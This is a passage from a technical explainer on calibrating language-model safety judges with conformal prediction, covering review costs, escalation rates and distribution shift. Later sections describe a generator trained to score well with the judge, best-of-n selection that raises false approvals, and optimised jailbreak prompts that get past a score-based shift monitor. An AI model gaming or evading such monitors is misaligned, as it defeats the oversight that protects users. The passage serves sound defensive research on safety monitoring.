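Marginal calibration is also a weak baseline in the tabular study. It covered 30.5% of the rare class while sending 12.5% of cases to people, whereas a single cut-off chosen by cost correctly flagged 80% of the rare class with no human review. Class-conditional calibration covered 62 points more of the rare class than marginal calibration but only 12 points more than the single cut-off, and it required review of 38% of cases. Some of the rare cases it covered were marked ambiguous rather than identified as rare,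 so it may not have identified more of them automatically than the cut-off did. The study doesn't report how many common cases the cut-off flagged by mistake, so its overall performance is unclear.

### When a review is worth its price

Singh and colleagues derive the highest price at which human review still saves money. They compare class-conditional calibration with a single cut-off that rejects an output when its probability of being unsafe exceeds c_R/(c_A + c_R), where c_A is the cost of a false approval and c_R the cost of a false rejection. Let A₁ and R₁ be the false approval and false rejection rates of the single cut-off, A₂ and R₂ the same rates under class-conditional calibration, and E the escalation rate. With prevalence π, the break-even price of a review is

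[π × c_A × (A₁ − A₂) + (1 − π) × c_R × (R₁ − R₂)] / E.

The numerator is the saving from fewer automatic errors, and dividing it by E gives the saving per review. This assumes that reviewers are always right.

The study gives each wrongly approved unsafe output a weight of 10 (c_A) and each wrongly rejected safe output a weight of 1 (c_R). With these weights, the single cut-off in the running example falls at 1.51. It approves 80 unsafe outputs and rejects 627 safe ones, for a total loss of about 1,430. Class-conditional calibration at 5% approves 25 unsafe outputs and rejects 475 safe ones, for a total loss of 725. The reduction of about 700, spread over 1,462 reviews, is 0.48 per review, so review is worthwhile if each one is weighted at less than about half a wrongly rejected safe output.

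If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the break-even price drops to about 0.34. One in 20 outputs in the review queue is unsafe, so these mistakes add an average loss of 0.10 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.15 per review.

More serious harm does not always make review more valuable in this formula. If c_A rises to 50, the single cut-off drops to 0.86, almost the same as the approval threshold, and the break-even price rises to 0.95. Nearly all the benefit then comes from saving safe outputs that the single cut-off would reject. At c_A = 100, the single cut-off is stricter than the approval threshold and approves 14 unsafe outputs, while class-conditional calibration approves 25. The break-even price falls to 0.73. A team that considers unsafe approvals this harmful would also need to lower α_U.

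Rejecting an output without review costs at most c_R, so a review can't be worth more than c_R if the alternative is a well-chosen cut-off. Yet Singh and colleagues report break-even review costs that rise from 0.82 to 4.35 as c_A rises from 5 to 50. With c_R at 1, a review at 4.35 would cost more than four times the most that rejecting the output could cost.

The study also gives two average costs for the single cut-off, 0.340 in a table and 0.510 in the text. The price of a review can't explain the difference, because the single cut-off never uses human review. For class-conditional calibration, the table gives an average cost of 0.143. At a review rate of 0.383 and a price of 0.5 per review, the reviews alone would cost 0.383 × 0.5, or about 0.19, which is more than that total, so the table seems to leave out the price of reviews. If so, the break-even price is (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or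 about 0.51 per review.

The study also reports a "cost-controlled" version that sends 71.9% of cases to people and has an average cost of 0.021. Its stated rule is the same as for ordinary class-conditional sets, which is to decide when there is one label and defer otherwise. The study doesn't explain why this version defers almost twice as many cases as the ordinary sets. The low cost is unsurprising if human review is assumed to be free and always correct. The coverage and abstention rates are more useful evidence than the claimed savings.

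Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov leave out a different cost, that of decisions on the common class. They calculate that class-conditional calibration gains 1,557 units per 1,000 rare-class decisions on BBBP, when a wrong decision costs 5 and a laboratory test costs 0.5. But the common class has 3.26 compounds for each rare one, and its coverage fell from 98.1% to 89.6%. If those additional misses were wrong single labels, they would add about 277 errors and cancel nearly 1,400 units of the gain, even before the cost of extra tests.

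Those extra tests are probably substantial. The study reports that the overall share of compounds with one label stayed near 95%, but an average set size of 1.26 means that at most 74% could have had one label. A safety team would usually treat rejecting a safe output as less serious than approving an unsafe one, which would make the result more favourable. It still has to count reviews of both classes, because most will be of safe outputs.

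Staffing can matter as much as the price of each review. If a system handles 10,000 outputs a day and each reviewer can check 240, raising escalation from 12.5% to 38.3% increases the minimum staff from six reviewers to 16. Those 16 would have almost no spare time, so a busy hour could create a long queue. Singh and colleagues suggest raising α when reviewers fall behind. This shortens the queue when most undecided sets are ambiguous, but it does so by letting the system approve more unsafe outputs.

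### Checking many criteria at once

A 90% guarantee for each criterion doesn't give a 90% guarantee for the whole photograph. In the passport study, all 14 sets contained their true labels for only 27% of images. If the criteria were independent, the figure would be 0.90^14, or 23%.

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error among the criteria, so each of the 14 criteria had an error level of 10%/14, or about 0.7%. Joint coverage rose to 91%, but under marginal calibration 96% of images had at least one undecided criterion and needed a retake. Under class-conditional calibration every image needed a retake, because at that error level the method needs at least 139 examples of each violation in the calibration set, and even the most common violation usually had fewer.

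A safety judge that checks for several types of harm can limit false approvals without joint coverage. If it approves an output only when every check returns {safe}, it can approve an output with a given harm only if the check for that harm misses it. So if each check has a class-conditional error level of 10%, the judge approves such an output with probability at most 10%, with no correction for the number of checks.

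Adding checks increases false rejections of safe outputs. Each passport check wrongly flagged 3.9% of compliant cases. If those errors were independent, 14 checks would reject about 43% of photographs that met every requirement, since one confident violation was enough for rejection. The synthetic dataset had no ordinary compliant photographs for testing this. The nearest substitute was a group of 69 images that met all 14 criteria but showed the head too large in the frame, a fault that BioGaze doesn't check. The system rejected 68 of them and sent the other to a retake. These images differed from the calibration data, so the result may exaggerate the problem, but it shows why a team needs to measure false rejections for the complete set of checks.

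## What changes when the judge is a language model?

Unlike the classifiers in those three studies, which return a probability for every case, a language model returns text, so a team that uses one as a safety judge first has to convert its answer into an unsafe score. Some conversion methods give only a few distinct scores, so there may be no threshold that meets the chosen α_U and still approves any cases.

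### Three ways to get a score

The first method uses token probabilities. The judge answers with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the team reads the raw scores (logits) that the model gave to both words. If these are z_unsafe and z_safe, the unsafe score is

u = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

The first scoring method uses the judge's token probabilities and suits guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. The second method asks the judge to state a number, such as the probability that the output is unsafe, so it works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. The third method runs the judge several times and uses the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score, so five runs allow only six scores.

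*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the three methods on six general-purpose models, using about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. For each method, Hu removed the least confident verdicts step by step, measured the error rate among the remaining verdicts at each step, and averaged those rates. Token probabilities gave the lowest average error for all six models. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 8.2% with token probabilities, 9.7% with stated confidence and 16.3% with agreement over five samples.

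For every model, stated confidence was closer than token probability to the model's actual accuracy. This advantage matters little here because conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores, so a team that can read token probabilities should probably use them. However, Hu's comparison mixes both kinds of error, while t_U depends on how the judge ranks the unsafe outputs it scores as safest.

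The wording of the prompt is also part of the judge. Hu's models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. On a benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of benign ones. After Hu swapped the two letters, it missed 2% of harmful items and flagged 73% of benign ones. A threshold calibrated with one prompt has no guarantee with another, even if the model is the same.

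### Overconfident and polarised scores

Overconfidence in guard models is an old problem. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, whether or not the verdicts were right. Hu found the same overconfidence in all six general-purpose models. Temperature scaling reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it would leave the prediction sets unchanged, as with simpler classifiers.

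A judge with a small average gap can also miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the smallest gap of the six, at 12.7 percentage points, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Its gap on harmful items alone was 31 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of benign content. The overall gap would not help a team predict either model's escalation rate.

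Reasoning before the verdict can push scores even further towards the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before classifying text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

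Extreme scores aren't necessarily tied. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 both round to zero, but a threshold can separate them if the team stores the logits instead of rounded probabilities. This helps only if the order of the extreme scores is related to harm. Na's result at the 1% limit suggests that the order was poor among the highest scores, which determine automatic rejections. Na doesn't report the order among the lowest scores, which determine approvals.

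Repeated sampling would add little for this guard. Na ran the guard's reasoning five times on each input and found that two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases. A split vote among five runs makes at least four of the ten pairs disagree, so at most 0.025/0.4, or about 6%, of text cases can have had one. The other 94% would still score exactly zero or one.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, skips the reasoning and computes a probability in one pass. Its confidence was within 4.3 percentage points of its accuracy on average. When it left undecided the half of cases it was least confident about, the error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. The rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images.

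These error rates combine false approvals and false rejections, so, like marginal coverage, they put no useful limit on false approvals when unsafe outputs are rare. Using confidence to choose which verdicts people review can also fail. In Hu's results, sending the least confident half of verdicts to people reduced OLMo-2-7B's error rate only from 32% to 25%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

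### When too many unsafe outputs share the lowest score

Suppose a judge gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 12% of unsafe outputs score 0. If t_U is 0, the system approves nothing. If t_U is anything above 0, the system approves every output that scores 0, including that 12% of unsafe outputs. So no deterministic threshold can approve anything and still cover 95% of unsafe outputs.

Calibration detects this. If 12 of 100 unsafe examples score 0, the p-value for "unsafe" at a score of 0 is (12 + 1)/101, or 12.9%. This exceeds α_U = 5%, so the unsafe label stays in every set. The rank rule gives the same result. Since r is 5 and the fifth lowest unsafe score is 0, t_U = 0.

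This can add a lot of work for reviewers. If 80% of safe outputs also score 0 and 5% of all outputs are unsafe, then out of 10,000 outputs, 7,600 safe and 60 unsafe ones share the lowest score. All 7,660 go to reviewers, who would find about one unsafe output in every 128 they read.

Randomised tie-breaking can recover some of the lost approvals. For each new output, the system draws a random number V between 0 and 1 and computes

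p = (G + V × (E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of unsafe calibration examples, G is how many of them score lower than the new output, and E is how many have the same score. For an output that scores 0, this gives p = V × 13/101. The system approves the output if p is at most 0.05, which happens when V is below about 0.39. Out of the 7,660 outputs, it approves about 2,950 safe and 23 unsafe ones, and 4,684 go to review. The average false approval rate over calibration sets is then 5%, as intended.

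As with the coin toss for small samples, chance then decides which outputs a person checks. Someone who submits the same unsafe output five times has a 91% chance of getting it through at least once. A team could give exact repeats the same draw by computing V from the text itself, but a small change in wording would still produce a new number. The random rule also doesn't make the judge better at ranking outputs. Among those that score 0, the approved ones are just as likely to be unsafe as the ones sent to review.

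### What coarse scores did in an email filter

*ConformalGuard* used 39,935 emails to measure the effect of coarse scores. It tested three judges. The researchers fine-tuned one of them, a small language model called BERT, for the task. They asked the other two, the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to state the probability that an email was phishing. The unwanted class was 29% phishing and 71% ordinary spam.

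*ConformalGuard* calibrates on 2,000 legitimate emails and limits how many legitimate emails the filter flags, so its guarantee corresponds to α_S. It does not limit how much phishing gets through, which is the kind of error that matters most for a safety judge. The table compares a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal one, both aiming for at most 1% false positives.

| Judge | Distinct scores | Recall, tuned | False positives, tuned | Recall, conformal | False positives, conformal |
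|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

With Claude, the tuned threshold allowed four times as many false positives as intended. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference to either commercial model, because they left the same groups of tied scores on each side of the threshold. Conformal calibration met the target for all three judges, but with GPT-4o the false positive rate had to be far below the target. The next available threshold would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, so calibration used the one that flagged 0.1%, which lowered recall by 32 points.

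Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with false positives at 1.1% on the test emails. But 17.2% of its decisions then depended on the random draw, and 7.0% changed from one draw to another. For Claude, random tie-breaking raised recall by less than one percentage point.

Averaging repeated scores is another option. The researchers averaged three GPT-4o runs with some randomness in the answers, which produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2% at 0.5% false positives. A single random run produced 33 distinct scores but a recall of only 28.5%, about half that of the ordinary version, which had 10 distinct scores. More distinct scores are therefore not enough if the extra ones are mostly noise. Averaging seems the better choice for a safety judge because it can improve the ranking, but it takes three times as many model runs, and the team has to settle the whole procedure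 before calibration.

If the classes in the same email data are reversed, phishing and spam represent unsafe outputs. GPT-4o has a threshold that misses 4.7% of them, just inside a 5% limit. But with 300 unsafe calibration examples, the system can use that threshold only if at most 14 score below it, and the expected number is 14.1. In nearly half of calibrations, the system would have to use the next lower score as its threshold and hold back more legitimate emails. When a judge's scores are coarse, its escalation rate can therefore change a lot from one recalibration to the next, even if the judge and the traffic stay the same.

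Newer models may give finer scores than these two. A team can check by counting the distinct scores on its own calibration set and measuring the fraction of unsafe examples that have the lowest score. If that fraction is above α_U, more labels won't help until the team changes the scoring method.

### How much review would a real guard need?

A brief search found no study that measured both unsafe-class coverage and escalation for a guard model or language-model judge under conformal calibration. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies conformal prediction to safe and harmful prompts, but it uses a small 14-class text classifier and compares coverage with prediction-set size. Any estimate of escalation therefore has to rely on published error rates.

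Na reports one pair of rates at almost exactly the right level. ResponseGuard can check an answer after each sentence and stop it as soon as the unsafe score reaches 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of benign ones. Na doesn't report an escalation rate, but we can calculate a range from these two rates with the earlier formula. If 5% of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the guard holds back 475 unsafe answers and about 2,708 safe ones. If the team lets the system reject 5% of safe answers automatically, reviewers get about 2,233 safe answers and between 0 and 475 unsafe ones. The escalation rate is then between 22% and 27%, compared with 14.6% for the judge in the running example.

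This probably overstates the review needed for finished answers, because checking after every sentence gives a benign answer many chances to reach the threshold by accident. But the 95% is a rate observed on test data, and a team that wanted to guarantee it would need a lower threshold.

Hu reports false alarm and miss rates for four guard models from 2024 and, for reference, the newer general-purpose model gpt-5.4-mini. All five missed far more than 5% of harmful items at their usual cut-offs, so a team that kept only the models' verdicts, without a finer score, could not automatically approve anything at α_U = 5%.

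With finer scores, a lower threshold could reach 5%. The last two columns below are estimates, not Hu's results. They assume, as in the running example, that scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width. The last column sets both error levels at 5%.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Safe outputs held back at α_U = 5% | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 24% | 19% |
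| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 30% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 34% | 29% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 42% | 37% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

The estimates depend heavily on the normal curves. Without them, WildGuard's published rates only show that it would hold back between 13% and 60% of safe outputs. The lower figure is its current false alarm rate, which can't fall when the threshold is lowered. The upper figure assumes that scores below the current cut-off are in random order. The team would then have to hold back 54% of everything the guard now passes to cut misses from 10.9% to 5%. If those scores were all tied, the team would have to hold back every output.

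The estimate for gpt-5.4-mini is especially optimistic because the model does not expose its token probabilities and only outputs a confidence score on a 10-point scale. The estimate also covers seven benchmarks, while the guards' rates exclude the one on moral judgments, so small differences in the table are not very meaningful.

Some benchmarks push the estimates up because they contain a much higher share of benign items written to look harmful, such as questions about "killing" a computer process, than ordinary traffic does. WildGuard and Aegis trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, which may make their rates look better than they are.

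Easier tasks need much less review. In the reversed email example, if 5% of emails were unwanted, limits of 5% on missed phishing and spam and 1% on false rejections would send at most 5.4% of emails to human reviewers with Claude as the judge, at most 8.2% with GPT-4o, and none with BERT. If the limit on misses were 1%, the share sent to reviewers with Claude could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, because Claude's lowest published threshold still misses 3.0% of unwanted emails and it is unknown whether the model has a usable score below it.

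Based on these figures, an escalation rate of around 20% to 40% seems plausible for guard models on difficult safety benchmarks when both error levels are 5%. That range is too uncertain to use for deciding staffing levels, because none of the underlying studies calibrated a threshold for unsafe outputs.

### Outputs on which people disagree

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, studied this with online comments that at least ten people had labelled. The majority vote decided whether a comment counted as toxic. They measured disagreement as

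d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|,

where a is the share of people who called the comment toxic. If everyone agrees, d is 0. If six out of ten call it toxic, d is 0.8.

Under majority labels, a comment that six out of ten labellers call toxic counts the same in calibration as one that all ten call toxic. If only four call it toxic, the comment counts as safe, so approving it is not counted as a false approval. The bound therefore does not cover harms that only a minority of labellers recognise.

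A team could count an output as unsafe if, say, three out of ten people object, but this can greatly increase the number of outputs that need review. Suppose the running example has another 200 contested outputs, with scores centred on 1.25, halfway between the safe and unsafe averages. If they count as safe, t_U stays at 0.855 and the system approves about 35% of them. If they count as unsafe, t_U falls to about 0.20 and the system approves 15% of them, but it also holds back 42% of clearly safe outputs, up from 20%.

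Prediction sets that contain both labels don't reliably identify cases people disagree about. Villate-Castillo and colleagues compared marginal and class-conditional calibration using a DistilBERT classifier with a 90% coverage target. The correlation between two-label sets and human disagreement was only 0.28 with marginal calibration and 0.24 with class-conditional calibration. Of the comments sent for review, the classifier would have got 41% wrong with marginal calibration and 35% wrong with class-conditional calibration. They report neither the review rate nor the coverage of toxic comments, so it is unclear what class-conditional calibration gained in return.

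Their solution was to train the classifier to predict disagreement as well as toxicity. A comment goes to a moderator if its prediction set contains both labels or if the upper end of its predicted disagreement range exceeds a limit the moderator chooses. This followed human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of about 0.46. But a typical version that caught 85% of the contested comments also flagged 56% of the others. Another caught 95% and flagged about 43%, but its ranges contained the true disagreement only 79% of the time, against a target of 90%.

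Using language models to label the calibration set would hide the disagreement instead of resolving it. Hu asked two models from different companies to relabel 150 benchmark items. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, the models had a kappa of 0.91 with each other (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but only 0.68 and 0.61 with the benchmark's own labels. Twenty-five items are too few to show which labels were better. Still, a threshold calibrated on the models' labels would limit only the outputs those models consider unsafe.

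## When does the unsafe-class guarantee stop holding?

The bound on false approvals assumes that unsafe outputs in deployment are exchangeable with the unsafe examples used to set t_U. It doesn't depend on how common unsafe outputs are, so it can still hold when their prevalence changes a lot.

### A change in prevalence

Suppose the share of unsafe outputs rises from 5% during calibration to 20% a month later, but the distribution of outputs within each class stays the same. The calibration outputs and the later ones are no longer exchangeable as a whole, because the later ones are more likely to be unsafe. But the earlier proof ranks a new unsafe output only against the unsafe calibration examples. Their scores still come from the same distribution, so the chance of approving it is still at most α_U. The same holds for safe outputs and α_S.

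Marginal coverage has no such protection. If c_U and c_S are the coverage rates for unsafe and safe outputs, a move from prevalence π to π′ changes marginal coverage by

(π′ − π) × (c_U − c_S).

In the running example, marginal calibration covered 38% of unsafe outputs and 98% of safe ones. When unsafe outputs make up 20% of the total, overall coverage drops from 95% to 86%, even though the judge and its thresholds are the same. Overall coverage would stay the same only if both classes had equal coverage.

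Reviewers notice the change even when the guarantee holds. The next table covers 10,000 outputs and uses the class-conditional thresholds that kept false rejections at 24 (t_U = 0.855 and t_S = 2.80).

| Prevalence | Unsafe outputs approved | Human reviews | Unsafe outputs among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1,975 | 57 (3%) |
| 5% | 25 | 2,125 | 284 (13%) |
| 20% | 100 | 2,688 | 1,138 (42%) |

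The number of approved unsafe outputs quadruples between the last two rows because α_U limits the fraction of unsafe outputs that the judge approves, not the number. A team that can tolerate only a fixed number of unsafe approvals per day has to lower α_U when prevalence rises.

The prevalence of unsafe outputs probably seldom changes alone. A surge usually comes from something like a new product feature or a new group of users, which also tends to bring different kinds of unsafe output.

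### New kinds of unsafe output

A new kind of unsafe output breaks exchangeability within the unsafe class. The false approval rate can then rise or fall, depending on how the judge scores the new outputs. In the running example, unsafe scores centre on 2.5. If the new kind centres on 1.5 with the same spread, the system approves 26% of it. If it also makes up a fifth of all unsafe outputs, the false approval rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 26%, or 9.2%. With the same share but scores centred on 3.5, the rate falls to 4.1%. Until someone labels examples of the new kind, the team can only assume the worst case, where the system approves all of it and the rate at that share is 24%.

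Scores can also change when the item being judged stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions, then changed the text surrounding each question. For a pool of four models, coverage fell from 90% to 76%. In a group of low-confidence questions just inside the original threshold, it fell from 87% to 47%. With a separate threshold for each model, three of the four were still below target. Calibrating in the new context restored 90% coverage, but the share of questions the system could answer without a human fell from 44.6% before the change to 3.6%.

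Those were not safety judgments, but a safety judge may also read a conversation history, retrieved documents or another model's opinion along with the output. If it does, its calibration examples need the same kind of context.

### A rare category with 60% coverage

The guarantee can hold exactly and still leave one kind of harm poorly protected. Suppose 500 unsafe outputs include 25 in a rare category, and the system approves 25 of the 500 in total:

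| Unsafe outputs | Number | Approved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare category | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Everything else | 475 | 15 | 96.8% |
| All unsafe outputs | 500 | 25 | 95% |

Every assumption still holds here, and a check on labelled data might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 100 unsafe outputs would contain about five from the rare category. If the judge approved two of those five, the 95% confidence interval for that category's false approval rate would run from about 5% to 85%.

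The guarantee fails if the rare category, where coverage is only 60%, becomes a larger share of unsafe outputs. If that share rose to 30%, average coverage would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 96.8%, or 85.8%, and the false approval rate would be almost three times α_U. This can happen without any new kind of harm or any change in how the judge scores each category.

### Red-team and synthetic examples

Red-teaming, or trying to make a system produce harmful outputs, is a quick way to collect unsafe examples. But t_U will be too high if red-teamers write blatant examples, and too low if they look for cases that fool the judge.

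In the running example, calibrating on blatant examples centred on 3.5 gives t_U = 1.855, and the system then approves 26% of unsafe outputs in use. Calibrating on difficult examples centred on 1.5 gives t_U = −0.145. This lowers the false approval rate to 0.4%, but with t_S at 1.645 the escalation rate is 49% instead of 14.6%. A team that can't match its examples to real traffic would usually prefer examples that are too difficult, because reviewers will notice that their queue is too long, while there is no comparable warning when t_U is too high.

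Synthetic examples can be wrong in less predictable ways. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase harmful prompts and found that 14% to 20% of a checked sample were refusals still labelled as harmful. Leong's software also cut every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of 300 long examples the classifiers received only the harmless text around the harmful passage. In a calibration set, examples like these would probably get low scores and pull t_U down.

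### A generator that learns to pass the judge

If a developer trains a model to get better scores from the judge, the model's outputs come to depend on the judge's mistakes. Unsafe outputs that the judge wrongly scores as low-risk become more common, so the false approval rate rises. Calibration on the model's earlier outputs doesn't limit how far the rate can rise.

Choosing among several outputs has a similar effect without any training. Suppose a system generates ten candidates and keeps the one with the lowest unsafe score. If all ten are unsafe and their scores are independent, the chance that the selected one scores below t_U is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single candidate. The same figure applies to a system that requests another answer after each rejection or escalation, up to ten answers in total. Calibration therefore has to use the outputs that remain after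 selection, from the final version of the generator.

### Detecting a shift without new labels

Human labels arrive slowly, so a team may want a warning based on the scores alone. Leong tested one on four classifiers that screen prompts: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models fine-tuned for the task. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sets. These sets included paraphrases, mixed-language text, and prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

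The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift. He ran every combination of classifier, prompt set and window size with 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as detections, because the alarm came after the change and a matched stream without a change raised no alarm. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the classifiers. For one classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five different sources, so the alarm level also has to be calibrated on representative traffic.

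These results show that the monitor can detect a very large change. The prompts were all harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so the prevalence of harmful prompts jumped when the wording changed. Leong acknowledges that the tests do not measure a loss of accuracy. A change in prevalence alone could trigger this kind of alarm without invalidating class-conditional coverage.

The monitor can also fail to detect that the guarantee has stopped holding. Suppose the unsafe outputs in the running example start to have the same score distribution as safe ones. The false approval rate rises from 5% to 80%, but at 5% prevalence the cumulative distribution of all scores moves by at most 3.9 percentage points. That shift is hard to detect with 100 scores, because sampling error alone produces a difference of more than 13 points about one time in 20.

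Leong's simulations suggest the same. The 100-score monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when about 20% or more of the traffic was altered. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, could detect changes to 4% of traffic, but took around 930 prompts. The score monitor did worst on 22 prompts optimised to get past one of the classifiers. When applied to that classifier, it missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the prompts scored like harmless ones.

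In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) look for a more specific change, a stream of attack prompts that no known attack method explains. They compare a language model's internal representation of each prompt with examples from each known method, and compute a conformal p-value for each comparison. An alarm requires strong evidence against all the known methods, so a switch from one known method to another should not trigger it.

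Two detectors were tested with eleven attack methods and four language models, treating one method at a time as unknown. One detector, which averages the evidence over ten prompts and requires three high averages in a row, flagged 45.8% of the streams that switched to the unknown method. The other, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, flagged 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 1,835 streams that each used a single known method. Detection was much harder when the unknown method resembled a known one (the correlation between distance and detection rate was 0.98).

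Qian and colleagues also added the detectors to two existing guardrails in a replay of stored prompts. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. This intercepted another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded, but also meant intervening on another 8% to 16% of prompts. They assumed that escalation always prevents the harmful response.

An alarm is a reason to collect labels or stop automatic approvals, but it does not provide a valid t_U. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the old t_U still works, because the better of the two detectors missed about a third of the switches.

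### Reweighting the old calibration set

After an alarm, the team could give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new traffic. The ideal weight for an input x is p_new(x)/p_old(x), its probability density in the new traffic divided by its density in the old. Reweighting can restore coverage if the mix of inputs has changed but each input would still get the same human label.

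Leong estimated the ratio by training a logistic regression to tell old inputs from new ones using the safety classifier's embedding, a list of numbers that represents each text. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every calibration example got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration nearly unchanged, and the system reports no error.

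The fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier was the exception. Its coverage had fallen from 91% to 39.5% on paraphrases, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For Llama Guard, reweighting raised coverage only from 17.5% to 19%.

Part of the problem is that the embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and there were only 300 calibration examples. When Leong split one classifier's unshifted data at random, the regression still separated the halves with 94% accuracy on its training data, but performed close to chance on held-out data. A team can run this check before relying on the weights.

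Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, partly restored coverage. On the public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong measured this recovery on only one of the prompt sets and did not record how many prediction sets contained both labels, so the amount of human review required is unknown.

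The experiment also provides little evidence about class-conditional calibration, because all the calibration examples were safe and all the prompts after the change had unsafe labels. The low coverage figures therefore describe unsafe prompts under a threshold set using only safe examples. Class-conditional calibration would have had no finite t_U on that data and would have approved nothing. Reweighting would not fix this, because there were no unsafe calibration examples to reweight.

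### Wrong human labels

Because the guarantee covers only agreement with the human labels, labelling errors can move the true false approval rate in either direction.

Marking safe outputs as unsafe lowers t_U, and when unsafe outputs are rare, even a small error rate can lower it a lot. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs in the running example, then out of 10,000 outputs, 95 safe ones join the 500 unsafe ones. About 16% of the "unsafe" calibration examples are then really safe, which is close to the share of refusals among Leong's paraphrases. If the errors are random, t_U falls from 0.855 to about −0.51. The actual false approval rate drops to 0.1%, but the system holds back 69% of safe outputs instead of 20%. Having a second reviewer check every low-scoring "unsafe" example would catch most of these errors, but checking only those examples can bias t_U upwards if the second reviewer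 overlooks subtle harm.

If reviewers mislabel unsafe outputs as safe at random, t_U changes little, because the remaining unsafe examples still represent the class. But reviewers are more likely to miss subtle harms, which the judge may also score low. If they miss the 10% of unsafe outputs with the lowest scores, calibration sets t_U so that the system approves 5% of the other 90%. The system also approves all of the missed 10%, so it approves 14.5% of unsafe outputs in total.

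### Several outputs from one conversation

Outputs from the same conversation tend to have similar topics, wording and scores. Treating them as separate calibration examples breaks exchangeability, because an output from a new conversation is not interchangeable with ten outputs from an old one.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a team has 60 unsafe examples, ten from each of six conversations, and that all ten outputs in a conversation have the same score. At α_U = 5%, t_U is the third-lowest of the 60 scores, which is the score shared by all ten outputs in the lowest-scoring conversation. An unsafe output from a seventh conversation is equally likely to have any rank among the seven, so it scores below t_U with probability 1/7. The average false approval rate is therefore about 14% instead of the intended 5%.

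With more conversations, the average across calibrations can be close to target, while individual calibrations still vary more than the earlier formulas predict. Suppose 300 unsafe examples come from 30 conversations, ten from each, and whether an output falls below the threshold has a within-conversation correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent examples.

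For shift monitoring, Leong recommends sampling across independent sessions, much as Luo and colleagues took one trajectory per driving scene. For a safety judge, sampling one random unsafe output per conversation would restore exchangeability if the conversations are exchangeable. The bound then applies to an unsafe output picked the same way from a new conversation. This sampling gives long conversations less weight than an average over all outputs would, which matters if judges do worse late in a conversation.

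Even when the 5% bound holds for single outputs, the risk over a whole conversation can be higher. If a conversation contains ten unsafe outputs, each with a 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is between 5% and 50%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

### Recalibrating on escalated cases

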